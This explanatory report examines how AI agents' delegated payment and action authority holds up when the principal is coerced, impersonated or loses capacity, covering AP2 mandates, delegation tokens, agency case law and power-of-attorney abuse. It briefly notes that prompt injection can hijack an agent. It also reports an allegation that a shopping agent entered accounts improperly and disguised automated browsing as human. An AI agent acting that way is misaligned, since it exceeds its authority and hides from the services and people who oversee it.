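# Safeguarding an AI agent's delegated authority when its principal is coerced, impersonated or loses capacity

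## What a valid signature proves about the person behind an AI agent

An AI agent is software that plans and takes actions for someone, such as comparing fares, filling in a form or paying a bill. The person it acts for is the principal. (The term "AI agent" is written in full because "agent" in law already means a human who acts for a principal.) A delegation is the principal's grant of authority, including its scope, limits and duration. The AI agent usually presents it to others as a credential, which is data or a device, such as a token, a passkey or a signing key, that other systems accept as proof of identity or permission. The counterparty is the bank, shop or office that receives the AI agent's request and must decide whether to honour it based on that credential.

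Delegated authority can go wrong even when all the software works as designed. Someone may coerce the principal into giving an instruction or impersonate the principal, or the principal may lose capacity, the ability to make a particular decision at the time it must be made. Families, banks and courts have faced all three problems for as long as people have signed powers of attorney, the documents that let one person act for another. But a clerk handling a transfer at a bank counter might question it, whereas an AI agent may make a transfer without anyone seeing it. It is difficult to restore that check without placing the principal under surveillance or overruling a competent adult.

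### One request, four stories

A 78-year-old woman has an AI agent that pays her bills and is allowed to move up to $5,000 a month from her savings. The agent receives a signed request for $4,000 from her phone. She may have sent it freely to pay the deposit on a roof repair. Her son may have threatened her into sending it. A thief may have her phone and know the PIN. Or she may have dementia and have approved a payment she can no longer understand.

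The signature is valid in all four cases. Its bytes would differ even if she signed the same text twice, because ECDSA, the signature scheme in Google's published payment examples, normally mixes a fresh random number into each signature. That number has no connection with her state of mind. The amount doesn't distinguish the cases either, since $4,000 is under the limit she set.

Refusing whenever there is doubt is not a safe default, because only the last three stories describe failures. If the first is true and the agent withholds the money, she may lose the roofer, and the agent has treated her as someone whose judgment no longer counts.

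### Following one payment

The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) is a clear example of where the four stories stop being visible. Google created this open protocol and in 2026 gave it to the FIDO Alliance, the industry body behind passkeys. In AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, the basic object is the mandate, a signed authorization. A closed mandate covers one specific transaction. When the user is present, they see that transaction and approve it directly. An open mandate, which the user approves in advance, sets conditions under which the AI agent may complete a purchase later, with the user absent. The AI agent then signs the closed mandate itself. These "human not present" purchases are a key addition in version 0.2, and the FIDO Alliance gives the example of scarce goods that sell out before a person can tap a screen.

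Suppose that in January the 78-year-old lets her AI agent reorder heating oil once a month from one supplier, for at most $400 per order.

To get the principal's approval, the AI agent drafts the terms and restates what it understands her to want. The terms then appear on what AP2 calls a Trusted Surface, a screen that runs on deterministic code with no language model and asks for a fingerprint or some other authentication before it records consent. If the screen works as intended, the recorded consent shows that somebody passed the phone's check while the terms were displayed. If the check is a PIN, that could be anyone who knows it. (The discussion of impersonation covers how often biometric checks err.) The recorded consent does not show that the principal read or understood the terms, or that she was alone in the room.

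The supplier and the bank never observe this check. They rely on whoever vouches for the screen, and AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* allows two arrangements. In one, an outside issuer, such as a bank, has given her a credential of her own, and her key signs. In the other, counterparties trust the company that provides the AI agent, and the company's key signs, so the signature proves only that the company's system recorded an approval.

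A signing key is a long secret number that software combines with a text to produce a signature. Anyone who has the matching public key can check that the signature matches the text, and the check fails if even one digit of the text changes. The open mandate for the oil names the supplier, the acceptable goods, the ceiling and the monthly schedule. It also contains the AI agent's own public key, so a thief who copies the mandate cannot use it without the AI agent's secret key. A valid signature proves that whoever signed the mandate had the signing key and that the terms have not changed since. AP2's designers assume that nobody can reliably prevent prompt injection, in which hostile text on a web page hijacks a language model, so they treat the AI agent as a potential attacker. A hijacked AI agent cannot raise her $400 ceiling, but the signature does not protect her from the person next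 to her on the sofa.

In July the AI agent finds oil at $380, assembles the order, signs a closed mandate with its own key and presents it with the open mandate from January. The July signature proves that the AI agent she named in January still has its key, but it provides no information about her more recent than January.

AP2's designers recommend that an open mandate expire as soon as the task allows, and the sample mandates in the documentation last exactly one hour. But the sample rule for recurring payments permits one payment a month for twelve months, which requires a much longer mandate. A 78-year-old could lose capacity during that time. Whether her grant would remain valid is a legal question, and the answer varies by legal instrument.

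Her savings limit involves the same trade-off. AP2's first version is built around card payments, with bank transfers still to come, but its rules illustrate the choice a designer would face. The budget rule caps the AI agent's total spending under one mandate, not its spending per month. Allowing up to $5,000 a month in as many payments as needed would therefore require a new one-month mandate every month. The alternative is a single year-long mandate that allows one payment of up to $5,000 each month. Monthly mandates would bring her back to the screen twelve times a year, compared with once for the year-long mandate. Each visit gives her a chance to reconsider and may reveal something odd, but it may also get her used to tapping yes.

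Last, the supplier checks the chain of signatures, confirms that the order matches the one it issued, and tests it against each condition in the mandate. The provider of the payment credential, perhaps a digital wallet, does the same for the payment before it releases a token. A condition the verifier does not recognise counts as failed. These checks establish that the order falls within the terms set in January. If the supplier doubts that it can meet those terms, it can call her back to confirm, and the bank can demand an extra authentication step.

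Asking the principal to confirm is the only step in the sequence that checks what she wants now. It works well when the AI agent has misread an old instruction, but it is weak against coercion, impersonation and loss of capacity, because the request will normally arrive on the same phone that gave the first approval. A son who is coercing her can watch her approve it, a thief who has her phone can approve it himself, and if she is confused, she may tap yes a second time.

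If a user later disputes a charge, the mandates and receipts serve as evidence of what she and the other parties saw. AP2's documentation calls this proof of intent "non-repudiable", meaning that the signer cannot plausibly deny having signed. This is the evidence everyone needs when the dispute is over whether the AI agent invented an order, but if the user signed because her son frightened her, it is still a flawless record that she agreed. The documentation's list of threats covers stolen mandates, altered payments, manipulated shopping choices and an AI agent that uses the same permission twice. In each of them, the attacker has stolen data or corrupted software. The list doesn't include someone pressuring the user, or a user who no longer understands the screen.

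### Tokens that name both the person and the AI agent

Mandates cover purchases. For most other things an AI agent might do, such as reading a calendar or filing an application, the usual mechanism is OAuth 2.0, an older protocol behind the familiar request to let one service access another. For example, a calendar service can read a traveller's itinerary from an airline without learning the airline password. The user approves once, the calendar service receives an access token, and the access can continue while the user is offline. Engineers intended OAuth to allow offline access from the start, and this feature makes it attractive for AI agents.

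*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) proposes a design for authenticated delegation, which lets a third party verify that it is dealing with an AI agent, that the agent acts for a specific human, and that the human has granted the permissions it needs. The design uses three tokens. An ID token describes the user, as in an ordinary login. An agent-ID token describes the agent and can list its capabilities and limits. A delegation token, which the user signs, links the other two and adds the scope, the expiry date and an address where a service can check whether the user has withdrawn the grant. For the scope, South, Marro and colleagues prefer machine-readable rules about resources, such as specific folders, accounts and spending limits, to plain-language instructions, which a model can misread or an attacker can manipulate.

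The user's signature prevents forgery, but it cannot ensure that she knew what she was granting, whether she or someone else used her key to sign. South and colleagues therefore claim too much when they write that the signature in their proposal is there both to prevent forgery and to ensure that the user "knowingly granted" the listed privileges.

The OpenID Foundation maintains the login standards that this design builds on. In a paper for the Foundation, *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, South (2025) observes that AI agents often act through their user's own login, so a service's records cannot distinguish the agent from the user. South calls this impersonation and proposes replacing it with tokens that name both the user who delegated and the AI agent that acts. This is a sound reform, but it does not detect a person who passes for the user. If a thief used the 78-year-old's phone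 to instruct her AI agent, the token would name her and the agent but not the thief.

The same paper treats revocation as largely unsolved. An AI agent may have passed its authority on to other agents, and there may be no immediate way to tell all of them that the user has changed her mind. South's partial remedy is to cap how many times a credential works, which limits the damage if revocation comes late. Even perfect revocation needs a principal who is able to revoke. A woman under threat cannot easily do so in front of the person threatening her. Someone who has lost her phone may have no way to revoke, and someone with dementia may have forgotten that she granted the authority.

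Both papers warn against relying on more frequent approval, because people who face a stream of permission requests begin to approve them by reflex. South's alternatives are a policy that the user sets once and software enforces, and a risk check that lets routine actions through and sends unusual ones to a trusted device for approval. Either would reduce the number of requests, but an approval would still be a tap on a device.

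### Authentication, authorization and the remaining gap

Authentication confirms an identity, and authorization determines what that identity may do. Luitel (2026), in *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money*, gives an example in which every record is accurate but the purchase is unauthorized. Someone tells an AI agent to find a shirt for less than $30 and not to buy it, and the agent buys one. The shop receives a valid access token that allows checkout, which the user may have approved weeks earlier. It doesn't receive the instruction not to buy, which stays within the systems of the company that provides the agent.

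Luitel's remedy is a signed record of the specific task and its limits, a reference number that follows the task through every company involved, and a check against those limits when a payment is made. AP2 supplies some of this but does not specify who bears the loss or how long anyone must keep the records. In the United States, the AI AGENT Act, a bill Senator Mark Warner introduced in July 2026, would take a similar approach by generally requiring AI agents that act for users to keep real-time records. NIST, the US standards agency, has proposed starting with AI agents inside organizations and possibly addressing consumers' agents later.

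All of that would settle the case of the shirt, where the authorization check was too coarse, but not the case of the $4,000 payment. That payment is signed with her key, the amount is within the grant, the action matches the instruction, and no one has tampered with the log. Authentication and authorization would both succeed even if she were being robbed.

A valid signature does not prove that the consent behind it was legally valid. Rida (2025) explains in *When an AI Agent Says 'I Agree,' Who's Consenting?* that under European law an AI agent has no will of its own, so the consent is always some person's, and mistake, fraud and duress (including the abuse of someone's dependency) still undermine it. A representative's authority also fails if the third party knows it is being abused. The EU's planned digital identity wallets will be able to hold an attestation that X may buy up to €100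 of goods for Y, which merchants will be able to verify online. A court may one day set aside such a transaction even if every signature is valid, but it would do so long after the money had gone, using evidence from outside the credential.

### What companies are building

The industry is focusing on how to prove permission. In April 2026 the FIDO Alliance (2026) set up a working group on how people delegate to AI agents, chaired by members from CVS Health, Google and OpenAI. It also began work on payment specifications based on two contributions, AP2 and Mastercard's open-source Verifiable Intent. Verifiable Intent divides purchases much as AP2 does. In its immediate mode the user confirms the final values, and in its autonomous mode the user sets constraints, such as a racket and some balls for under $300 from a named shop, and the AI agent does the rest. EMVCo, the card industry's technical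 standards body, is developing a way for the parties to a card payment to look up what the consumer authorized, according to PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026). In PYMNTS's *Agentic Payments Are About to Break the Meaning of an Authorized Transaction* (2026), Troy Mann of the bank-technology company FIS posed the industry's questions of who gave the machine permission to spend and whether the bank can prove it.

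These are good questions, and a bank that could answer both would still not know which of the four stories it was in.

Products are ahead of the standards. Google's agentic checkout already buys things on a store's website at the user's direction, while AP2's documentation places purchases that users fully delegate in "the near future". *Visa Uses Payment Credentials to Verify AI Agents* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that Visa released a new version of Visa CLI, its wallet for AI agents, in November 2026. Some AI agents bypass these payment systems and work through the user's browser. Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 over one such agent, the Comet shopping agent, alleging that it entered customers' accounts improperly and disguised automated browsing as human activity. Perplexity disputes this. When an AI agent operates an ordinary web page as its user would, the shop may have no signed limits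 to check and may not know that an AI agent is there.

### Three failures behind one signature

| Failure | Who holds the key | Whose will the request expresses | What might reveal it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coercion | The principal | That of the person threatening her | A different answer when someone reaches her alone; a new payee; unusual haste |
| Impersonation | A thief, or a relative who knows the PIN | The impersonator's | A call to a number already on file; a new device; changed habits of use |
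| Lost capacity | The principal, or the AI agent under an older grant | Her own, without an understanding of the decision, or that of whoever is guiding her | She cannot explain what the payment is for; repeated or contradictory instructions |

The second entry for lost capacity involves no suspicious request. If she had capacity when she signed the oil mandate in January but can no longer manage her affairs by July, the AI agent keeps acting on it. Nobody has stolen or forced anything, and there is no new signature to examine.

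The credential contains none of the signs in the last column, so someone has to ask her or watch how she behaves. Each sign also has innocent explanations, since competent people pay new roofers in a hurry, replace their phones and forget what a charge was for.

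## What happens in law to an agent's authority when the principal loses capacity

Suppose the 78-year-old signs a mandate in January that lets her AI agent buy heating oil each month, and then has a stroke in March. In April her signature still verifies, but whether anyone still has authority to buy oil for her is a legal question. Courts have ruled on that question for human agents since at least the 1870s. Their answers conflict, mostly over who should lose money when nobody involved knew that the principal had lost capacity.

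Traditionally, an agent's authority ends when the principal loses capacity, because agency depends on the principal's control. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third)* (2006), a summary of the common law that US courts often follow, defines agency as a relationship in which one person agrees to act on another's behalf and "subject to the principal's control". A principal who cannot understand a decision cannot direct, correct or cancel it, and an agent should not be able to do for her what she could not do for herself. Section 3.04 accordingly tests the principal's capacity when the agent acts, not when she appointed the agent. Capacity can also differ between decisions, so after a stroke she might lack the capacity to sell her house but still have the capacity to order oil.

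### Boots, shoes and a defamation suit

In *Drew v Nunn* (1879), Nunn, while he was well, had led a tradesman, Drew, to believe that Nunn's wife could buy on his credit. Nunn then became insane and entered a mental home, and his wife went on ordering boots and shoes without paying for them. When Nunn recovered, Drew sued him for the price.

The English Court of Appeal made Nunn pay, but its three judges gave different reasons, which Higgins (1961) compares in *The Effect of Insanity on Agency Transactions*. Brett thought that the insanity had ended the wife's authority. He still held Nunn liable because Nunn had presented her to the shop as his agent, and of two innocent people, the one whose representation caused the trouble should bear the loss. Cotton saw no need to decide whether her authority had ended, because Nunn was liable in any case for whatever she ordered before Drew had notice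 of Nunn's insanity. Bramwell held that insanity short of dementia did not end her authority, and nobody had shown that Nunn's amounted to dementia.

Higgins explains this by separating authority from power. Authority is the permission the principal gives the agent. Power is the agent's ability to bind the principal to outsiders, and it can outlast the permission. In Higgins's example, a collector tells an auctioneer that a friend will bid for him, then privately withdraws the friend's instructions. If the friend bids anyway and wins, the collector must pay, because nobody told the auctioneer. Nunn's wife could likewise have kept her power after losing her authority.

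In *Yonge v Toynbee* (1910), the agents had to pay costs for acting after their principal lost capacity. Toynbee, facing a defamation claim, appointed Wontner & Sons as his solicitors and wrote to tell the other side. He then became insane. Unaware of this, his solicitors accepted the writ, entered an appearance and filed a defence. When they found out, they told their opponents, who asked the court to strike out the proceedings and make the solicitors personally pay the wasted costs. Two lower rulings refused to charge the solicitors, but the Court of Appeal ordered them to pay.

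The court relied on *Collen v Wright* (1857), under which anyone who claims to act for another implicitly promises that the authority exists. An agent can break that promise innocently, and Wontner & Sons had been breaking it since the day their client lost capacity. One of the three judges agreed only "Reluctantly, and not without doubt", but the decision has lasted. 33 Bedford Row's *Solicitor issuing claim without authority (Collatory Case)* quotes a 2005 judgment that treats the decision as the basis for costs orders against solicitors who sue or defend without authority.

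Textbooks have tried to reconcile the two cases by saying that Nunn had held his wife out to the shop as his agent and Toynbee had not held out his solicitors. Higgins rejects this because Toynbee had named his solicitors in a letter to the other side, which is a very clear way to represent them as his agents. Higgins's own explanation depends on what each man could have done in person. English law generally enforces a contract with a person of unsound mind unless the other party knew of the condition, so Nunn could have bought the boots himself. Toynbee could not have defended a lawsuit without a representative appointed by the court. Higgins would therefore let the agent's power survive unless the outsider knows of the incapacity or the principal could not have entered the transaction personally. An advantage of this rule is that a shopkeeper would be neither better nor worse off for dealing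 with an agent, but it was a proposal for reform, and the cases still conflict.

### A contract that outlived the client's capacity

Over a century later, an English court had to decide whether a principal's loss of capacity ends the contract with the agent, as distinct from the agent's authority. The Law Gazette's *Blankley v Central Manchester and Manchester Children's University Hospitals NHS Trust* gives the facts. Brain damage during an operation had left Diann Blankley with fluctuating capacity. While she had capacity, she hired solicitors under a conditional fee agreement. She later lost capacity again, the Court of Protection appointed a partner at the firm as her deputy (the English term for a guardian), and her claim settled for £2.6 million plus costs. The firm's bill was £372,724. The hospital trust, which had to pay those costs, argued that her incapacity had automatically ended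 the fee agreement, so it owed nothing for work done under the deputy.

A costs judge accepted the argument, but the High Court reversed him. According to Mental Health Law Online's *Blankley v Central Manchester and Manchester Children's University Hospitals NHS Trust*, the High Court held that the end of a solicitor's authority does not by itself frustrate the contract with the client. (A contract is frustrated when an unforeseen event makes it impossible to perform or radically changes what performance involves.) Solicitors Journal's *Recognising the practicalities in Blankley* (2015) adds that the agreement expressly ended if the client died, which suggested that the parties did not expect incapacity to end it too. In January 2015 the Court of Appeal agreed with the High Court. Everyone had known that the client might lose capacity again, and when she did, it only caused a short delay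 until a deputy could give instructions for her.

The Court of Appeal left open whether her incapacity had ended the solicitors' authority in the meantime. Watts (2015), in *Contracts Made by Agents on Behalf of Principals with Latent Mental Incapacity*, argues that an agent can hold actual authority for as long as the agent is reasonably unaware of the incapacity, even if the principal already lacked capacity when making the appointment. Death is unambiguous, unlike many cases of incapacity, and Watts suggests that this is partly why it ends authority whether or not the agent knows of it.

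Watts's rule would have spared Wontner & Sons liability. It would also bind incapacitated people to more bargains, and they would stay bound for longer when their decline was harder to see. That seems tolerable for an oil delivery at the market price, but much less so for a gift of someone's savings.

### The American notice rule

The American Law Institute's rule protects agents who are unaware that the principal has lost capacity, and some who are aware. Under section 3.08, a principal's loss of capacity to do an act ends the agent's authority to do it only when the agent has notice that the loss is permanent or that a court has found the principal to lack capacity. An outsider who deals with the agent is also protected until the outsider has such notice. Notice includes having reason to know, as well as actual knowledge. Death and revocation also take effect on notice, under sections 3.07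 and 3.10. Under section 3.11, an agent who has lost actual authority can still bind the principal as long as outsiders reasonably believe that the authority continues.

The words "permanent" and "adjudicated" matter after a stroke because doctors may not know for months how much a patient will recover. An agent who knows about the stroke may therefore still lack the required kind of notice. This lets the agent keep paying the electricity bill while the principal recovers from temporary confusion, but authority can also continue through the months when the principal is least able to supervise it.

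Section 3.09 partly corrects this by ending authority when circumstances should lead the agent to conclude that the principal "no longer would assent" to the action, whether or not there is a diagnosis. If the 78-year-old is in a rehabilitation hospital and her house is empty, a sensible agent would ask whether she still wants a full tank every month. She might want just enough to keep the pipes from freezing. Section 2.01 has a similar effect, because it makes actual authority depend on what the agent reasonably believes the principal wishes when it acts. An approval given in January is evidence of her wishes in July, but the agent must also consider what has happened since.

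### Durable powers

Under the traditional rule, a power of attorney lapsed when the principal lost capacity, so it was of little use to people who wanted an agent because they expected to lose capacity, for example through dementia. Legislatures therefore created the durable power of attorney, which continues after the principal loses capacity. England's version is the lasting power of attorney. In the United States, the main text is the Uniform Power of Attorney Act of 2006, a model statute that most states have adopted.

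Section 104 of the Act makes every power of attorney under it durable unless the document expressly says that incapacity ends it. Under earlier American statutes, a power ended when its maker lost capacity unless the document said it would continue. The new default is presumably what most signers want, but someone who signs without thinking about incapacity now grants a power that survives it.

Under Section 110, a power ends when the principal dies or revokes it, when its purpose is accomplished, when its own terms end it, or when the attorney-in-fact dies, resigns or loses capacity and no successor is named. The principal's incapacity ends only a power that is not durable. Even then, an attorney-in-fact or an outsider who acts in good faith without actual knowledge of the incapacity still binds the principal. This is the opposite of the rule in *Yonge v Toynbee*. It is also narrower than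 the Restatement's "notice" test, because having reason to know does not count. The passage of time does not end the authority unless the document sets a limit, whereas AP2's designers recommend short-lived mandates.

Authority under a durable power of attorney rests on the principal's earlier choice, the attorney-in-fact's legal duties and the courts' ability to step in, rather than on the principal's present control. An AI agent's mandate also records an earlier choice, but it comes with neither of the other two safeguards.

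### The oil order after the stroke

In this example, the stroke in March took away her capacity to buy oil. The AI agent orders more in April, when nobody connected with the purchase knows about the stroke. In June her daughter tells the AI agent's provider about it, but nobody tells the supplier. The table treats the AI agent as though it were a human agent.

| Rule | The April order | The June order |
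|---|---|---|
| *Drew v Nunn* | She owes the supplier the price | She still owes it, because the supplier has no notice |
| *Yonge v Toynbee* | Authority ended in March; the agent must compensate the supplier | The same; the agent's knowledge makes no difference |
| Watts | The agent still has authority, being reasonably unaware | Authority has ended if the daughter's account revealed the incapacity |
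| American Law Institute, section 3.08 | Authority continues | Authority probably continues until a court rules or the loss is plainly permanent |
| American Law Institute, section 3.09 | Authority continues unless other facts suggest she would object | Authority ends for any order she would evidently no longer want |
| Uniform Act, power not durable | The order binds her if the agent acted in good faith | An agent who knows of her incapacity loses that protection |
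| Uniform Act, durable power | Authority continues | Authority continues |

*Blankley* is not in the table because it concerns a different contract. By its reasoning, the principal's subscription to the AI agent would not end merely because she could no longer give instructions, particularly if someone could soon be appointed to give them for her. The provider could keep charging its monthly fee while its authority to spend her money was in doubt.

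The last row assumes that someone holds a durable power. The AI agent cannot hold one, because the Act requires a "person", which includes a company but not a program. If she had named her daughter, her daughter would have kept that authority after the stroke and could decide about the oil. The Act covers electronic records whether or not they use the words "power of attorney", so a subscriber agreement that authorized the provider itself to act in her place might arguably qualify, and it would be durable by default. If so, she could have given a software company authority over her affairs during dementia by accepting its terms while she was well.

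### Who might bear the loss

Current law treats an AI agent as an instrument of whoever uses it, not as an agent in the legal sense. The American Law Institute defines agency as a relationship between two persons who both assent to it, and software is not a person and cannot assent. A court would therefore have to decide whether the rules in the table apply to the software only by analogy or apply instead to the company behind it.

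One option is to treat the AI agent as the principal's tool, so that the order counts as her own. The court must then decide when she agreed to it. If she agreed in January, when she set the terms, she had capacity and the purchase stands. By June, when the software placed the order, she had lost capacity, but even if the court chose that date, she would probably owe something. In England and Wales, for example, under section 7 of the Mental Capacity Act 2005, a person who lacks capacity must pay a reasonable price for necessary goods, and heating oil for an occupied house very likely counts as necessary.

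The other choice is to treat the provider as the one claiming to act for the principal. This is more plausible under the AP2 arrangement in which the provider's key, not the principal's, signs the record of approval. The supplier is then relying on the provider's word, much as Toynbee's opponents relied on Wontner & Sons, and *Yonge v Toynbee* would make the provider liable for claiming an authority that had lapsed. Higgins finds a way to soften that result in *McLaughlin v Daily Telegraph* (1904), in which a wife had sold her husband's shares under a void power of attorney. Australia's chief justice thought that the companies could claim against her and that she could recover from her husband whatever benefit he had received. On that reasoning, if the AI agent bought $380 worth of oil and only $150 worth ever heated the house, the provider would owe the supplier $380 and could recover $150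 from the principal, leaving the provider with a loss of $230.

The supplier might bear the loss if it knew about the stroke and delivered anyway. The bank is better protected. Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code (the commercial statute that US states share) covers wire transfers and some other payments. Under it, a payment order remains in effect despite the sender's incapacity unless the bank knows that a court has found the sender incapacitated. Most everyday consumer payments fall under other rules.

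The provider is usually the best placed of these parties to notice a change and to insure against the cost, which is an argument for making it pay. But a provider that has to pay for every undetected decline will either watch its older customers closely or refuse to serve them.

### What the provider can be said to know

Most of these rules depend on what somebody knew. An AI agent that exchanges messages with its user every day may produce evidence of decline before her family or doctor has any. Suppose that in May, before the daughter's call, the provider's monitoring software detects that the 78-year-old has asked four times in one morning whether the oil has come, and marks her account "possible cognitive decline", but no employee reads the entry.

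That entry probably would not satisfy section 3.08, since four repeated questions do not show a permanent loss of capacity. It might count under section 3.09, which depends on what an agent *should* conclude about the principal's wishes. The Uniform Act requires actual knowledge, and it is unsettled whether a company actually knows something that only its software has inferred.

In the closest decided case, hackers posing as a supplier persuaded Studco, a metal fabricator, to send four payments to a new account in 2018. Studco named the supplier on each payment, but the account belonged to a woman whom the scammers had also fooled. The credit union that held the account had software that warned that the names did not match. Even a missing initial could trigger such a warning, and nobody read the hundreds or thousands generated each day. A trial judge ordered the credit union to repay $558,868.71,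 but a federal appeals court reversed the order in *Studco Building Systems US, LLC v. 1st Advantage Federal Credit Union* (Judge Niemeyer, 2025). The statute required actual knowledge of the mismatch, no individual at the credit union had it, and the credit union had no duty to set up a routine for finding out. Hardy, Phillips and colleagues (2025), in *Fourth Circuit Limits Beneficiary Bank Liability in BEC Schemes, Requires Actual Knowledge*, add that a claimant cannot prove actual knowledge by combining what different employees knew.

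A rule that depends on actual knowledge can discourage institutions from investigating. In the Studco case, the credit union's compliance manager opened an investigation into the account after two suspicious overseas transfers, and more than $150,000 of Studco's money arrived afterwards. In a separate opinion, Judge Wynn thought a court could infer that the investigation had given somebody actual knowledge, though he still ruled for the credit union because he thought Studco could recover only from its own bank. On this reasoning, the credit union's legal risk came from the one employee who had looked into the account. A provider that reasoned the same way would switch off any feature that detects confusion, or keep the results where no employee would see them.

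*Studco* is weaker authority for AI agents than it first appears. The payment rule it applied expressly excuses the receiving bank from checking whether name and number match, and no comparable rule excuses the provider of an AI agent. A warning about a missing initial also differs from an entry about one woman's confusion. Other laws require less than actual knowledge. ElderLawAnswers' *Plaintiff Sufficiently Alleged Bank Knew About Elder Scam* describes a suit against Wells Fargo under California's elder-abuse statute, which covers those who assist in taking an older person's money when they "knew or should have known" of the harm. The federal court refused to dismiss the claim.

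Gilfix and Gicqueau's *How AI Fraud Alerts May Raise Banks' Elder Exploitation Risk* (2026) argues that as banks adopt AI fraud detection, the recorded alerts, and the decisions staff make on reviewing them, may become evidence of what a bank knew before it released a suspect payment. Each alert is dated, and a family's lawyer can demand it. Law360's *Strategies for Defending Banks in Elder Abuse Cases* (2025), by lawyers who defend banks, observes that victims and their families often turn to the bank to recover savings that a criminal took. Hardy and colleagues note that some courts have reached different outcomes from the one in *Studco*, and they expect plaintiffs to keep suing banks for negligence, breach of contract and fraud.

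Treating every automated inference as notice would be a poor solution. If a provider became liable as soon as its software detected four repeated questions, it would have good reason to freeze the account, even though many competent people repeat themselves. It would also have to study its customers' conversations for signs of dementia, which few of them would have agreed to. It would be better for notice to depend on whether a person has told the company something. When the daughter calls in June, or a court sends an order, the provider has specific information from an identifiable source and can check it with the principal. The law could require providers to keep a channel open for such reports and have a human read them, and it could treat an unread report as read. It is harder to set a rule for inferences that nobody has read. The least bad rule may be to hold a provider to whatever review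 it told its customers it would carry out, so that a company that advertises protection against exploitation cannot later defend itself by saying it ignored its own alerts.

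## How valid powers of attorney are abused

A durable power of attorney that let the 78-year-old's daughter order heating oil could also let her empty the savings account, and the bank would have every reason to accept it. *Durable Powers as an Alternative to Guardianship* (Whitton, 2007) explains that this kind of theft is hard to detect and stop because the attorney-in-fact usually has actual authority to carry out the transaction. The abuse lies in the transaction's hidden purpose, or in using the money against the principal's expectations or interests. Whitton, a law professor, was the reporter (chief drafter) for the Uniform Power of Attorney Act.

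### From the signing to the funeral

Suppose her son holds the power instead. The trouble may start at the signing, if he produces the form when her memory is already failing or stays beside her until she signs. A court can set aside a document obtained through undue influence, but banks will probably honour it until somebody sues. A notary will usually have confirmed who signed, as a PIN or fingerprint check does for an AI agent's mandate. The *Uniform Power of Attorney Act* (2006) is a model statute for US states, drafted by a national conference of lawyers (NCCUSL). Under the Act, anyone who accepts a notarised power in good faith may rely on it even if it is void, unless they actually know of the defect. The drafters acknowledge in the official comments that this puts the risk of an invalid document on the principal. They chose this rule because honest families were struggling to use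 their documents. In a national survey, 63% of lawyers reported occasional difficulty in getting powers accepted, and 17% reported frequent difficulty.

A parent can sign a power of attorney freely and in good health, and her son can abuse it years later, when he has debts and she can no longer follow a bank statement. Boyce-Mann (2026), in *Financial Abuse*, cites a 2024 survey report by STEP, an association of inheritance advisers, and the Alzheimer's Society, which found financial abuse most prevalent when nobody is sure whether a person has capacity, or when a representative is already acting for someone who lacks it.

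Lawyers have good reason to draft these documents broadly, because if one omits a task, the family may have to ask a court for a guardian. A general grant under the Act covers her house, bank accounts, investments, insurance, taxes and retirement plans. It also lets her son read and answer her mail. He needs that power to deal with the electricity company, but if he is dishonest he can use it to intercept the bank's warning letter.

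While a mother has capacity, she can check how her son uses her power of attorney. Once she loses capacity, Whitton points out, most state statutes don't assign anyone else to check, because lawmakers meant the arrangement to be private. If the son also tells his sister that their mother is too tired for visitors, he keeps away the person most likely to ask questions. Whitton lists isolation, cognitive impairment and dependence on the abuser among the commonly cited risk factors for exploitation.

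Sometimes the abuse is a single transfer of money. Police near Toronto have charged a man who held a 95-year-old's power of attorney with fraud, alleging that he transferred $900,000 to his own account (Wilson, 2026, *GTA man acting as 95-year-old’s Power of Attorney accused of stealing $900K*).

Whitton's examples are less obvious. A mother authorises gifts, expecting her son to continue her habit of giving equal amounts to all her grandchildren each year. After she loses capacity, he gives only to his own children. Another mother sets up joint accounts that will pass to her four children when she dies, and she lets the eldest change the arrangements in case another bank offers better interest. The eldest uses that authority to cut out a sibling after a quarrel. The balance never drops, so this mother's bank statements would look normal.

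Relatives may not learn of such changes until the principal dies. Terzo (2026), in *Dad Gives One Daughter Power of Attorney Over His $1.8 Million*, describes a father who made one daughter both his attorney-in-fact and his executor. When her siblings found the money gone, she was the person responsible for suing herself on the estate's behalf. The Uniform Act may let the siblings bypass her, since it allows a principal's descendants to ask a court to review an attorney-in-fact's conduct. They would still have to reconstruct years of transactions without the one witness who knew what their father wanted.

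### What relatives report

Several small US studies have asked families how the exploitation came about. *Elder Family Financial Exploitation by Power-of-Attorney Agents* (Vincenti and Chapman, 2019) reports interviews with 20 people from families in which an attorney-in-fact had allegedly exploited an older relative. They pointed to the perpetrator's personality, the victim's mental decline, the family's habits of sharing money and information, and how far apart everyone lived. *Understanding Risk and Protective Factors for Elder Family Financial Exploitation* (Vincenti and Chapman, 2019) covers a broader set of interviews, with 48 people in 18 states whose relatives had signed powers of attorney. Eighteen alleged exploitation, 27 did not and, strikingly, three did not know whether it had happened. Researchers choose people for such interviews because of their experiences, so 18 out of 48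 is not an estimate of how often abuse happens.

Crittenden, Bobitt and colleagues (2023), in *Power of Attorney Factors and Conditions Influencing Elder Family Financial Exploitation*, interviewed 31 relatives in 24 families that had experienced exploitation. The relatives complained of conflicts of interest between lawyers and attorneys-in-fact, lawyers who seemed to lack the necessary expertise, and secrecy about the arrangements. Crittenden and colleagues conclude that the law should require reporting, registration or both. The study cannot show that secrecy raises the risk of exploitation, because it included no families that had avoided exploitation, and those families may have been just as secretive.

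A survey by Vincenti and Steinman (2020), *Family Dynamics and Elder Financial Exploitation by Family-Member Powers-of-Attorney Agents*, included a comparison group and found that exploitation was more likely in families with conflict over fairness and with relatives who felt entitled to money or expected something in return for help. For example, a son who has driven his mother to every appointment for six years may see her savings as payment he is owed. But people who believe their brother stole from their mother will probably also remember him as greedy, so some of the association may come from hindsight.

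### Why nobody knows the rate

*Abuse of Vulnerable Older Adults by Designated Surrogate Decision Makers* (Bolkan, Teaster and colleagues, 2020) provides the most detailed US case data. It covers over 400 substantiated cases from adult protective services, the state and local agencies that investigate reports of abuse, in six geographically diverse counties. The victims were vulnerable people aged 65 or older living in the community. Of the perpetrators, 47% were surrogates, who held, or claimed to hold, authority to act for the victim. About 85% of the surrogates, or four in ten of all perpetrators, had powers of attorney. The other surrogates were guardians (8%) and representative payees (7%), who manage another person's government benefits. In almost a quarter of the cases, an agency had already substantiated an earlier report, but the danger had continued.

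These figures are shares of abuse cases, so they don't show how often powers of attorney are abused. Four in ten of 400 cases is 160, which would be one in a hundred powers of attorney if people in those six counties were using 16,000 of them, or one in a thousand if they were using 160,000. Nobody knows which is closer, because few US states register these documents.

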